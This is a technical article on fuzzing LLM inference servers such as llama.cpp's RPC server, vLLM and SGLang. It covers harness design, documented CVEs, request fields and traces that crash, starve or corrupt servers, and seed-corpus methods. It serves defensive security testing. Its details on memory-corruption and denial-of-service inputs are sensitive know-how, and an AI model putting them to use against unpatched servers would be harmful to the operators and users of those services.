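Rohlf's harness sends all its bytes before the server replies, so an input can't include an identifier that the server has just issued. A harness that tests the deeper code has to hold a conversation:

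1. It asks the server for a few buffers and stores the identifiers from the replies.
2. It reads a small number from the generated input, such as 2, and puts the second identifier into the next message.
3. It fills the remaining fields, such as dimensions and offsets, from the generated input.

The saved inputs then reproduce reliably, because they contain only the small numbers.

One Crucible harness sends well-formed messages for all 17 commands, and another concentrates on the command that runs a graph, which is a list of operations. The graph harness found two crashes involving null pointers within seconds of its first run. It continues after a failed assertion, so the tester should log those failures separately. Otherwise, the harness would hide failures like one listed by Rapid7, in which a client can trigger an assertion in the RPC server with bad tensor dimensions.

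Most of the serious defects come from the server's handling of tensor descriptions. A description includes a buffer, a position in memory and a shape, and the server has to check that the tensor lies entirely within the buffer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024), the server did not check the position at all in 2024, and version b3561 fixed that. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* reports that the server skipped the newer check if the buffer field was 0, meaning no buffer, so a client could read and write any memory in the process. Version b8492 contains the fix.

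According to the same record, the server still leaked memory addresses when it reserved a buffer, so Rohlf's proposed identifiers apparently never reached the released version.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) points out that the b8492 fix rejects a missing buffer but does not check the type of operation or its parameters. This is especially dangerous for one operation, whose parameters include the address of a function to call. A server should accept only operations from a fixed list that excludes this one. Crucible's harness originally covered only the first 80 operation types, so it missed this one, number 90. The bug report that Intruder describes closed automatically because nobody responded to it.

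Other defects depend on the order of messages. The server can store a graph and run it again later. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) reports that if the client freed a buffer before the graph ran again, the graph kept using the freed memory. Version b8585 contains the fix. A harness finds the bug only if one input can store a graph, free a buffer and run the graph again. AddressSanitizer then reports the first use of the freed memory. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) records a null-pointer crash in the function that runs graphs, for which a fix was still waiting for the developers' approval.

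The most recent defect became public on 26 November 2026. According to the official description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), a client could make the server write outside a buffer by copying data into a tensor with zero elements. The server skipped its bounds check for empty tensors, probably because they have no data to check, but still made the copy. Checking that the source and destination have the same size in bytes before copying would prevent this.

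The defect affects versions from b11450 until the fix in b12658. The first affected version came almost 3,000 builds after the b8585 fix, so nobody could have found this defect by fuzzing the server in the spring. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was the third critical flaw in this component in about five weeks, and that there were no known attacks. People who run llama.cpp on one machine and never start the RPC server are not affected. The project's documentation calls the component "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network.

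AFL++ should reach this case quickly with a harness like the one above, since zero is one of the boundary values it inserts. AddressSanitizer may still miss the failure if the copy lands in another valid buffer, so the harness build should also check the destination range just before each copy.

### The body of a chat request

Most model servers accept the JSON format that OpenAI introduced for its own service, and they parse the JSON before they do anything else.

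Parsing alone could crash NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program for serving many kinds of models. At Black Hat Europe in 2025, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz reported that Triton did not limit the JSON it parsed. Request bodies sent in chunks led to deep recursion and then to invalid frees, in which the program tries to release memory that it may not release. The logging, inference and model management endpoints all had the problem.

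A recursive parser calls itself for each nested bracket, and each call uses some of the program's stack. If a call takes 200 bytes, an 8 MB stack runs out after about 42,000 levels, which a 42 KB body can reach. AFL++ is unlikely to reach that depth by itself, because its largest counter bucket is "128 or more" and adding brackets beyond 128 brings no new coverage. The harness can help by repeating part of the input, as it does for long replies. The fix is to limit both the nesting depth and the total size. The server must count the bytes as they arrive, because a client that sends a body in chunks doesn't declare its length beforehand.

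After the JSON parser come the settings, which are easy to generate from a schema:

| Field | Values to try | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `max_tokens` | 0, −1, one more than the model's context length | The answer never ends, or the cache overflows |
| `temperature` | 1e-40 | Dividing a score of 10 by it gives 1e41, too large for a 32-bit number |
| `temperature` | `NaN` | A check for values below 0 accepts it, because every comparison with NaN is false |
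| `n` (number of answers) | 0, 100,000 | One request starts 100,000 jobs |
| `stop` | An empty string | Every text contains it |
| `logit_bias` | A token number beyond the vocabulary | The server writes past the end of the list of scores |

Standard JSON has no NaN, but Python's JSON library accepts it by default.

Some settings matter only later in the request. For example, the negative `n_discard` value that OSV records in llama.cpp caused harm only when the context filled up. A tester can set the context to 32 tokens so that even a short prompt fills it.

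Long lists can also overload a server that limits only individual fields. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026) describes how vLLM's completions endpoint accepted any number of prompts in one request and created a separate job for each. A one-megabyte body can hold about 250,000 one-letter prompts, so a limit on body size alone would not have helped much. The defect affected versions from 0.19.0 up to 0.26.0.

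#### Output formats and templates

A client that wants structured output can send a JSON Schema, a document that describes which JSON is acceptable. The server converts it into a grammar, and even a short schema can take a lot of computation to convert. Suppose a schema allows a list of up to 1,000 rows, each with up to 1,000 numbers. If the converter copies the rule for an item once per allowed repetition, it produces a million copies from a schema of about 100 bytes. Faisal describes a related defect in llama.cpp, in which a grammar could hang the server and exhaust its memory. Version b12604 contains the fix.

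Crucible has separate harnesses for converting schemas, parsing grammars and compiling grammars. The compiling harness also tests the check for left recursion, where a rule begins with itself, as in `list ::= list item`. A parser that expands such a rule from the left will keep expanding it without reading a character. All three harnesses are fast because they run without a model, and a short AFL++ time limit will catch grammars that take too long. The converter should limit the total number of rules it creates.

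A stub model can also test whether the grammar is correct. At each step, it picks a random token from those the grammar allows, until the answer is complete. The harness then checks the answer against the original schema with an ordinary validator. If the validator rejects the answer, there is a bug in either the validator or the code that converts the schema to a grammar.

Chat templates add another risk when clients can supply their own. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* reports that vLLM accepted templates in requests to several endpoints, and that a client could use one to exhaust the server's resources. The sandbox described earlier doesn't prevent this, since it allows an ordinary loop that runs a billion times. The simplest remedy is to accept templates only from the server's operator.

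### Images, audio and embeddings

Media files are compressed, so a small request can need a lot of memory. An image of 30,000 × 30,000 pixels takes 2.7 GB of memory at three bytes per pixel, but its PNG file can be under 3 MB if the image is all one colour. Python's usual image library, Pillow, therefore limits the number of pixels by default.

*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes how vLLM's code for the Nemotron-VL model family changed that Pillow limit for the whole process when it started. An unauthenticated client could then use up the server's memory with a crafted image. A harness that calls only the image decoder would not find this bug, because Pillow's normal limit would still apply. The harness has to create the model's own image processor first, as the server does.

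Several other vLLM defects involved a limit that the developers had written but the server applied too late or not everywhere:

- **Audio uploads.** vLLM limits compressed audio files to 25 MB by default. Debian's *CVE-2026-55646* records that versions from 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking its size. Version 0.24.0 fixed it.
- **Video frames.** vLLM normally takes 32 frames from a video. When a client sent the frames as a list of encoded images, the server decoded all of them, however many there were, according to Intruder. Version 0.19.0 fixed it, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5497* offers no adequate workaround for users who can't upgrade.
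- **Media from the web.** A request can contain the address of an image or audio file instead of the file itself. In versions up to 0.17.0, vLLM downloaded these files in full with no limit on their size, as releasealert.dev notes.

The audio defect is hard to see from outside because the server correctly returns an error saying the file is too large. A tester has to measure the server's peak memory for each request and report any request that uses far more than its size justifies. For the video defect, the tester can send the same frames by both routes and check that the server treats them the same way.

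A client can also skip the tokenizer and send embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model would normally compute from the tokens. vLLM loaded them with PyTorch, which can store a tensor in sparse form, as a list of the non-zero values and their positions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking those positions by default, so an out-of-range position made the server write outside the tensor's memory.

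The first fix only turned the feature off by default. VulnCheck's *vllm denial of service via unvalidated multimodal embeddings* reports that another part of vLLM, which handles embeddings of images and other media, still lacked the check until version 0.13.0. A fuzzing campaign that used vLLM's default settings would have stopped testing this code after the first fix, even though operators could still turn the feature on. The fuzzing build should therefore enable every optional feature that someone might use.

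### Keeping a real model loaded

Some defects appear only when the data reaches the model's own code. OSV describes a vLLM crash caused by a one-pixel image with models of the Idefics3 family. Software stores an image with its colour channels either first or last, and vLLM's image code inferred the order from the shape. It got the order wrong for a one-pixel colour image, whose shape is 1 × 1 × 3, and so computed the wrong number of image patches. The model then failed to split its results by that number, and the whole server stopped.

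In vLLM versions before 0.20.0, a prompt without any image could crash the server if its text spelled out the special tokens that mark where an image belongs, according to the Linux distribution NixOS. A dictionary of the model's special tokens helps a fuzzer find such cases. The server can prevent these crashes by treating special tokens in a user's text as ordinary characters, or by checking that the number of markers matches the number of images.

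To test this code at a reasonable speed, the harness loads a valid model once and changes only the input. In this constructed example, the three model functions represent the engine's own:

```cpp
static Model *model;

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerInitialize(int *argc, char ***argv) {
    model = load_model("tiny.gguf");          // once per process
    return 0;
}

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
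    std::string prompt((const char *)data, size);
    clear_cache(model);                       // remove the last prompt
    for (float score : next_token_scores(model, prompt))
        if (!std::isfinite(score)) abort();   // infinite or not a number
    return 0;
}
```

The model should be as small as possible. A model with two layers and random weights produces nonsense, but it runs the same code for shapes, caches and special tokens as a large model with the same architecture. At 50 milliseconds per run, a tester gets only about 1.7 million runs a day, so it makes sense to start with the inputs that AFL++ saved while using a stub.

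The engine should use one thread and no GPU. AFL++ loads the model before it starts copying the process, and a copy made with `fork` contains only the thread that called `fork`. If the engine created worker threads while loading, the copy would wait forever for threads it doesn't have.

Crucible does this for whisper.cpp, a C++ program that runs OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model. Its harness loads a model of about 77 MB, treats each input as up to five seconds of audio and runs the whole transcription. It reaches more than 225 functions that Crucible's model-loading harness never calls. Each worker loads its own copy of the model, so Crucible recommends using only two worker processes.

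That harness reads each group of four bytes as a floating-point number. One in 256 random four-byte patterns is infinite or not a number, so a random input of 1,000 samples has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Crucible lists the spread of such values as a defect to look for. But a server that receives 16-bit recordings can never pass these values to the model, so its harness should instead read two bytes at a time as a whole number and divide by 32,768. Otherwise, most of the failures it finds will be ones that no client could cause.

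Coverage gives less guidance here than in a parser, because a matrix multiplication executes the same edges whatever numbers it receives. Input lengths and shapes matter more than values, so the seeds should include an empty recording, a single sample, a prompt that exactly fills the context, a prompt one token longer, and images one pixel wide.

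## Testing a server with many requests at once

A busy model server works on many requests at once, and they share its scheduler, GPU and memory. Even when every request is valid, one can slow down, corrupt or stop the others. A harness that sends one request at a time and clears the cache before each, as it should, can't find defects in how requests affect one another.

### How valid requests can harm each other

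An engine runs a batch of many requests through one forward pass. With continuous batching, the scheduler chooses the members of the batch again at every step, so a short request can join while a long one is still running. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that continuous batching largely protects other users from attacks that force a model to write extremely long answers. The protection fails if something stalls the scheduling loop.

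Batching can also change an answer slightly even when the server has no defect. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A different batch shape can change the order, and the tiny difference in rounding may be enough to make the model choose a different word.

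Requests that begin with the same text, such as a system message, also share KV cache blocks, which the engine computes once. The engine counts each block's users and may reuse the block only when the count reaches zero. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim et al., 2026) describes an SGLang defect in this bookkeeping. When a request finished, the server freed a block that the prefix cache still listed. The next request wrote its own data there, and any later request that began with the cached text read the wrong data. No memory error occurred because the block was still inside the engine's one large GPU buffer.

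The third shared resource is the set of loaded adapters. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a large base model, so one server can offer many variants of the same model. Only a limited number of adapters fit in a batch, so the scheduler has to track which ones the GPU holds. Its record can be out of date while another part of the server is loading or removing an adapter.

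### A trace as the fuzzer's input

Zhao and colleagues built a fuzzer named GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer) for these defects. Its input is a trace, a list of events with the time at which each one happens. This constructed trace has four events:

| Time | Event | Request | Prompt family | Prompt length | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send | r1 | A | 48 tokens | Base |
| 5 ms | Send | r2 | A | 49 tokens | Base |
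| 12 ms | Cancel | r1 | | | |
| 14 ms | Send | r3 | B | 48 tokens | Adapter 1 |

The request identifier links a cancellation to its request. The prompt-family identifier marks prompts that share their opening text. With blocks of 16 tokens, r1 and r2 can share three blocks, and r2 needs a fourth for its last token. When the client cancels r1, the server should lower the reference count on the three shared blocks from two to one. If it frees them instead, r3 may overwrite them while r2 is still reading them.

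GRIEF mutates traces in three main ways. A timing mutation moves events. For example, moving the cancellation from 12 ms to 3 ms removes r1 before r2 arrives. An event mutation adds, removes or changes an event, for example by making a prompt one token longer. Splicing combines parts of two traces, so that a burst of adapter requests from one can arrive when requests from the other have nearly filled the cache. A mutator like this has to keep identifiers consistent, because a cancellation is only a useful test if the trace also contains the request it cancels.

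A tester can replay such a trace with a few lines of Python. Here `send` is a function that sends one request and returns the answer, and the times are in seconds:

```python
import asyncio, time

async def replay(trace, send):
    start = time.monotonic()
    tasks = {}
    for event in sorted(trace, key=lambda e: e["at"]):
        await asyncio.sleep(max(0, start + event["at"] - time.monotonic()))
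        if event["do"] == "send":
            tasks[event["request"]] = asyncio.create_task(send(event))
        else:                                       # cancel
            tasks[event["request"]].cancel()
    return await asyncio.gather(*tasks.values(), return_exceptions=True)
```

The replay is only approximately repeatable because the operating system may delay an event by a millisecond or so, which can move it into a different scheduling step. If a trace fails once, testers should therefore replay it several times before investigating.

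### Feedback without edge coverage

Edge coverage does little to distinguish such traces, because the scheduler executes nearly the same edges whether a block is free or another request is using it. GRIEF instead monitors latency, resource use and KV-cache events, such as the allocation and release of blocks, to choose which traces to mutate further. Latency is noisy, since a busy machine can make an ordinary trace look interesting. The cache events are more specific, but the engine has to report them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GRIEF's strongest structural checks depend on this reporting. To use the method on llama.cpp, a tester would first have to write an adapter and probably add the reporting.

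GRIEF is also much slower than AFL++. In the one campaign whose speed Zhao and colleagues describe, it ran fewer than 200 traces in about two minutes. At that rate, it would run at most about 48,000 traces in eight hours. At 4,000 runs a second, AFL++ tests that many inputs in 12 seconds.

Many engine bugs don't cause a crash, as Liu and colleagues found, so GRIEF also reports hangs, severe slowdowns, inconsistent cache events and changed answers. Changed answers are the hardest to judge because of the rounding described above.

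### Telling corruption from rounding

GRIEF checks a changed answer by replaying the trace and comparing log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to candidate tokens. The rule works like this:

```
replay the trace and record the log-probabilities

for each request in the trace:
    old = its answer in the first run
    new = its answer in the replay
    i   = first position where old and new differ
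    if there is no such position: go on to the next request

    gap = logprob(new[i]) - logprob(old[i])     // both from the replay
    if gap <= tolerance: the difference is harmless
    else:                report possible corruption
```

Only the first differing token counts. After it, the model is continuing two different texts, so the later tokens are no longer comparable.

Two constructed cases illustrate the rule, with a tolerance of 0.1 chosen for the example. In both, the server always picks the most likely token, so it does no random sampling.

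| Case | Old token | New token | Old token's probability in the replay | New token's probability in the replay | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | "multiplied" | "times" | 0.405 | 0.412 | 0.017 | Harmless |
| Wide gap | "63" | "87" | 0.0004 | 0.98 | 7.8 | Possible corruption |

In the first case, the model gave the two words almost equal probabilities, so a rounding difference could have decided between them. In the second, "87" was 2,450 times as likely as "63" in the replay. Rounding rarely changes a probability that much, so the original run probably used different data.

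The rule can miss real corruption in two ways. Damaged cache data may shift the probabilities only slightly but change the outcome of a near-tie, which counts as harmless under the rule. If the replay reproduces the corruption exactly, the two answers match and there is no difference to examine. Also running each request alone on a freshly started server solves the second problem, because the solo answer can't contain another request's data.

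### The campaigns and their counts

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on the engines vLLM and SGLang. They used one NVIDIA H100 GPU and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. They argue that running a small model on fast hardware makes the results more convincing, because an overloaded machine can't have caused the failures.

The paper's text gives 15 vulnerabilities, but the entries in its table add up to 13. It omits details of defects still under disclosure, which may explain the other two. In July, Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, where the project began as coursework, reported 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE entries, compared with 15 and two in the paper. Two CVE entries that appeared after the paper match failures it describes, which would account for the increase in entries. The sixteenth vulnerability may also have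 been found later. Both accounts give 10 vulnerabilities confirmed by developers, so that is the best figure to use.

### Contaminated answers

Zhao and colleagues studied three of the failures more closely. The first was a vLLM defect that seemed to let one request change another's answer. They tested it with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of maths word problems with known answers, GSM8K and GSM8K-hard. They ran each problem 10 times in each of three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the defect.

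The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, the model gave fluent, tidy but wrong answers to some problems, and the server reported no error. One problem was to find how many baby outfits a mother has after gifts of 24, twice 24, and 15. The model correctly answered 87 in all 10 runs alone. In all 10 runs with the trigger, it left out the first 24 and answered 63.

At least one wrong answer came from both a real disturbance in the model's output and the way the answer was scored. In a problem about chicken feed, the model worked out the correct value, 20, then rechecked it repeatedly until its answer was cut short. The scoring program took the last number in the text, which was 40.

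The cause is in dispute. The original report, *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (Zyz3366, 2026), attributes the defect to cache blocks that vLLM reuses without clearing, so that one request can read data left by another. In August, GCVE (2026) marked the entry, CVE-2026-7141, as disputed. According to the entry, the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party attributed the differences to rounding in batches of different shapes.

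Some of the paper's evidence fits the rounding explanation. Zhao and colleagues replaced the trigger's text with two unrelated texts, and the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. If the affected request were using data left over from the trigger, a different text should normally have changed the answers. Rounding depends much more on the lengths and timing of requests than on their words. In the outfits problem, the two answers first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other has "24 multiplied by 2", which looks like a near-tie in probability.

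The answers stayed stable alongside a normal request, but this is only weak evidence against rounding as the cause, because that request may not have produced the same batch shapes as the trigger. Reusing memory without clearing it is also normal, and it is harmless as long as the engine writes each entry before reading it.

Two more runs of the same trace could settle the question, one with `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`, a vLLM setting that makes results independent of the batch, and one with a build that clears every block before reuse. If only the first run restored the solo answer, the likely cause would be rounding, and if only the second did, it would be leftover data.

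Brachfeld also reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session. The maths experiment doesn't show this, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish its effect from direct leakage of text. Cheong and colleagues give firmer evidence that requests can contaminate each other. They replayed an old vLLM defect in which unused rows of a batch kept outdated block numbers and wrote into blocks belonging to other requests. In each run, their checker counted 276 such accesses, and 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the repaired version.

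### Starved requests

The second failure was a slowdown. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM, while a ninth kept sending valid requests one at a time, each for several answers.

| Phase | Ordinary requests that got a first token | Median time to first token | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 ms | 26.8 ms |
| During (47 minutes) | 16 | 18.8 s | 30.7 s |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 ms | 23.4 ms |

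The median rose about 1,550-fold, which understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that received anything. A starvation oracle should therefore count the requests that never get a first token as well as time the others.

The server stayed up and reported no errors. A trace of the operating system's scheduling in an equivalent run showed that the GPU was idle between steps. The unusual request added CPU work at every step, and the operating system repeatedly paused the loop that drives the engine. All requests depend on this loop, so continuous batching couldn't help them. Limiting the number of answers per request would reduce the problem, and moving the extra work out of the loop would fix it more completely.

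CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9540 (GCVE-0-2026-9540)* (2026) appears to describe this defect. It lists a denial of service in vLLM 0.19.0 and has the same reporter as the disputed entry. When it was published on 26 May, a proposed fix had not yet been accepted. Red Hat's data in the record, dated 25 November, list six products as fixed and 25 as affected.

### A crash that needed four conditions

GRIEF found the third failure, a crash in SGLang's adapter code, within about two minutes. The trace had 53 events and combined four conditions:

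- Requests to the base model filled much of the KV cache.
- Prompt lengths varied around the size at which SGLang splits a long prompt into chunks.
- Requests for the base model and two adapters entered the queue together.
- Several requests for one adapter arrived almost at once, which made SGLang load it while other work was still running.

SGLang handled each condition without trouble when the researchers tested it separately. When combined, the conditions made the scheduler's record of active adapters differ from the set that was loaded. The scheduler then built a batch that exceeded the adapter limit, and a failed assertion stopped the whole server. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about 10 seconds, usually on the first attempt.

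The log showed mostly normal batches and successful answers right up to the crash, so it was little help. The saved trace contained the order, timing, lengths and adapter names that a developer needs to reproduce the failure. The scheduler could avoid the crash by checking each batch against the loaded set just before running it and holding back any request that doesn't fit.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) lists the assertion failure as affecting all versions up to 0.5.10.post1. It rates the severity as low, partly because the failure is hard to trigger, and listed no solution as of August. Operators who serve many customers' adapters from one SGLang process might rate it higher, since ordinary traffic could produce the same combination by chance.

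Zhao and colleagues plot a "pressure score" that combines burst size, number of adapters, cache use and variety of prompt lengths. They calculated it only to illustrate the campaign, and GRIEF did not use it to choose traces, so the chart can't show that feedback guided GRIEF to the crash. Random traces with many adapters might have found the crash almost as quickly.

### What the campaigns left untested

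None of the three research questions in the evaluation involves comparing GRIEF with another fuzzer or with random traces. The results show that timed traces can find serious defects, but not how much the feedback contributes. A useful comparison would run GRIEF several times with feedback and several times without it, using the same seeds and time limit.

Testing only one small model, Qwen2.5, also limited the code GRIEF could reach. Cheong and colleagues reproduced 37 cache defects in vLLM and SGLang, 24 of them with models from families such as Phi-3, Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. Many of these models manage their caches differently from Qwen2.5, for example by keeping only a sliding window of recent tokens, and testing Qwen2.5 alone never runs that code. Several other defects occurred only when the server moved cache data between machines, which a test on a single GPU can't cover. A tester with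 limited time would probably learn more from one hour on each of eight small models with different architectures than from eight hours on one.

Other combinations of requests have since caused failures. Red Hat's *Bug 2497515 (CVE-2026-54234)* (2026) describes a denial of service in vLLM before version 0.24.0, caused by several valid requests with speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. Zhao and colleagues list speculative decoding among the features that future GRIEF adapters could cover.

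### Better checks for the same traces

KVGuard, the checker that Cheong and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses a weakness in GRIEF's oracle. GRIEF notices a cache defect only if it changes an answer, the speed, the server's survival or the sequence of cache events. KVGuard keeps a small record for each block of which requests may read or write it and which entries hold valid data. It checks this record at five points:

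1. when the engine allocates, shares or frees a block
2. when it builds the table that maps a request to its blocks
3. when it copies the table to the GPU
4. when GPU code looks up a block in the table
5. when GPU code reads or writes an entry

The checker detected all 29 past defects from the two engines' repair histories and found eight new ones. It reported nothing on the repaired versions. Most of the old defects showed no symptom in the replay. Of all 37 defects, 23 were visible only at the last three points, which events about allocating and freeing blocks don't cover.

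Cheong and colleagues suggest that GRIEF could use KVGuard as its oracle, but they did not test the combination. The slowdown would depend on the model. KVGuard slowed output by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model, but with a 1-billion-parameter model on vLLM, each token took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long. Fuzzers use small models for speed, so they would see the larger slowdown. KVGuard would still be much faster than NVIDIA's general GPU memory checker, which made the same small model about 116 times slower in a test where KVGuard made it 2.1 times slower.

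A tester could run GRIEF at full speed and replay under KVGuard only the traces that GRIEF keeps, much as AFL++ users send inputs to one sanitized instance. This setup has the same drawback, because KVGuard would never check a trace that damages the cache without producing unusual feedback.

*Fracture*, a smaller project by botirk38, takes the opposite approach. It saves the engine's internal state, alters it directly, for example by swapping two blocks, and runs the next step. This reaches rare states quickly and makes failures easy to repeat. But some of these states can't arise from any sequence of requests, and swapping two blocks would corrupt even a correct engine's output. Before reporting a failure found this way, the tester has to find a sequence of requests that leads to the same state.

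## Designing the seed corpus

AFL++ builds nearly all its inputs from the seeds, so the seeds largely determine how much code a run reaches in its first hours. A good seed is valid, because a program rejects an invalid one at an early check and never reads the rest. It is small, so that a random edit is likely to change something the program examines, and the program processes it quickly. It also reaches code that the other seeds don't.

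In *Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing*, Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues (2021) show how much seed validity matters. They fuzzed `readelf`, a Linux tool that prints the structure of program files, in ten-hour runs. AFLFast, an older variant of AFL, covered less than 1% of the code starting from a string of printable characters, and about 38% starting from one valid program file. AFL++ with CmpLog reached about 60% from a set of 366 valid files. However, a larger set did not bring the same extra gain on the five other programs they checked.

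### Why the weights have to go

Suppose a 13,000-byte GGUF file has 2,000 bytes of metadata, counting everything before the weights. A random one-byte change lands in the metadata 15% of the time, compared with once in 200,000 changes for a 400 MB model with the same metadata. The loader copies the weights without examining them, so changes to them almost never reach new code.

At 4,000 runs a second with one edit per run, about 615 edits a second land in the small file's metadata. The large file's metadata would get one edit every 50 seconds at that speed, but copying 400 MB takes 40 milliseconds at 10 GB a second. That allows at most 25 runs a second, or about one metadata edit every two hours. By default, AFL++ also reads only the first 1 MB of a seed, and a loader that needs the weights rejects the truncated file.

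Real models also have far more metadata than the small file's 2,000 bytes. A vocabulary of 32,000 words needs 256,000 bytes for the length fields alone, so the vocabulary has to shrink along with the weights. If the harness stops before reading the weights, the tester can cut the file off where the data section begins. Otherwise, it is easier to generate a new file with tiny tensors. Reducing the small file's weights from 11,000 bytes to 128 would put 94% of random edits in the metadata.

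### Collecting inputs and removing private data

AFL++'s guide recommends gathering valid inputs from test suites, bug reports and the internet. It also suggests modifying the program to save the data it receives to files. In the summariser, one added line can save every request it sends, and another can save every reply it gets. For model servers, documentation is a good source of seeds because it often has an example for each option.

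Files from old bug reports can be especially valuable seeds. Herrera and colleagues compared seed sets on Magma, a benchmark that puts old, fixed defects back into real programs. In the PHP code that reads photo metadata, three images from the project's regression tests triggered three of these defects without any mutation. Fuzzers that started from any of the other seed sets missed two of the three in every 18-hour run. The advantage is partly artificial, because the images were made for those defects. But programmers bring defects back or fix them incompletely, as they did in llama.cpp's GGUF parser.

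Recorded traffic contains names, passwords and confidential documents. The tester should remove them before the first run, because mutants contain pieces of the inputs they were made from. A phone number in one seed can end up in thousands of saved files, including one that the tester attaches to a public bug report.

Deleting the private text changes lengths and can change the path through the program. A safer method replaces each character with another of the same kind and size:

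```
before:  Call Zoë on 555-0132
after:   Aaaa Aaé aa 000-0000
```

Both accented letters take two bytes in UTF-8, so the length stays the same. Field names, role names and other values that the program compares must stay as they are, and access tokens need dummy values of the same length. `afl-showmap` lists the edges that an input reaches, so the tester can run it before and after the replacement to check that the seed still reaches the same ones.

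### Reducing the set with afl-cmin

Collected files repeat one another. Google's fuzzing service had 62,726 seeds for Suricata, a network monitoring program, when Herrera and colleagues examined them. Removing exact copies left 31,234, and `afl-cmin`, AFL++'s tool for reducing a corpus, left 145. The command for a loader harness is:

```
afl-cmin -i collected -o unique -- ./loader_fuzz
```

Each file covers a set of edges, and the tool looks for a small group of files that together cover every edge the whole collection covers. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem. No known method finds the smallest group quickly in every case, so `afl-cmin` approximates it. It starts with the edges that the fewest files reach and, for each edge not yet covered, keeps the smallest file that reaches it. In this constructed example, one edge stands for each feature:

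| File | Bytes | Header | Vocabulary | Quantised weights | Unusual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `plain` | 256 | Yes | | | |
| `vocab` | 420 | Yes | Yes | | |
| `q4` | 380 | Yes | | Yes | |
| `both` | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| `align` | 300 | Yes | | | Yes |

1. Only `align` reaches the alignment code, so the tool keeps it. This also covers the header.
2. `vocab` and `both` reach the vocabulary code, and the tool keeps the smaller one, `vocab`.
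3. `q4` and `both` reach the code for quantised weights, and the tool keeps `q4`.

The result is three files totaling 1,100 bytes. Two files, `both` and `align`, would have covered the same edges but totaled 1,200 bytes. The real tool also distinguishes between loop-count buckets, so it would keep both a file with 3 words and one with 100.

Herrera and colleagues wrote a tool that computes the smallest set of seeds that keeps the full corpus's coverage. Its sets were on average about a ninth of the size of `afl-cmin`'s, but fuzzers that started from them did not find significantly more bugs or reach significantly more code, so most testers can use `afl-cmin`.

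Dropping `both` makes a defect harder to find if it needs a vocabulary and quantised weights in the same file, because AFL++ then has to combine them again. It makes sense to add a few such files back by hand.

Qian, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Peeling Off the Cocoon*, describe another weakness. Their test function compares its input with "hello", one letter at a time, and crashes if all five letters match. Given the seeds "abcde", "jello" and an empty string, `afl-cmin` kept only the empty string, because all three fail at the first letter and it is the shortest. They ran AFL++ 30 times from each seed, for up to 24 hours. It found the crash in all 30 runs from "jello", after 135 seconds on average, but in only 9 runs from the empty string, after more than 11 hours on average.

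PoCo switches off the checks that stop the seeds and then selects again. In two hours, it added between 3 and 40 seeds to `afl-cmin`'s choice. With these larger sets, AFL++ reached between 0.2 and 51.4 more edges on average across eight Magma programs. This is a small gain, and Qian and colleagues, who built PoCo, consider its practical use limited.

A tester can avoid the most likely form of this problem by repairing seeds before reducing the set. Recorded chat requests, for example, name the production model. If the test server doesn't have that model, it rejects every request at the same check, and `afl-cmin` keeps little more than the shortest request. Changing the name to a model the server has before running `afl-cmin` preserves the variety of the requests.

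### Shrinking files, adding a dictionary and keeping new finds

`afl-tmin` shrinks one file at a time. It deletes blocks and replaces the remaining bytes with the character `0`, keeping each change that leaves the coverage the same. The 49-byte summary seed from earlier would shrink only to about 40 bytes in the repaired parser. The 41 characters between BEGIN and END put the copying loop's count in the 32–127 bucket, and about 32 of them have to stay to keep it there. With the option `-e`, `afl-tmin` ignores loop counts and shortens the text much further.

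`afl-tmin` works poorly on GGUF files because its deletions make the length fields wrong. If a harness never reads the weights, `afl-tmin` also deletes them, which makes the file useless for harnesses that do read them. AFL++'s guide calls minimizing the seed files optional and warns that it takes a long time. A tester who generates small files can skip it, because AFL++ also trims each input during the run.

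AFL++ comes with dictionaries for common formats, and its compiler can generate one from the program being tested. Setting `AFL_LLVM_DICT2FILE_NO_MAIN=1` makes the compiler leave out strings in `main`, which are mostly names of command-line options. `libtokencap`, also included with AFL++, records the strings the program compares while it runs. For a model server, the tester should add the field names from the request schema and the model's special tokens, but not its whole vocabulary. If 50 useful entries were mixed with 32,000 ordinary words, only 0.16% of the entries AFL++ picked would be useful.

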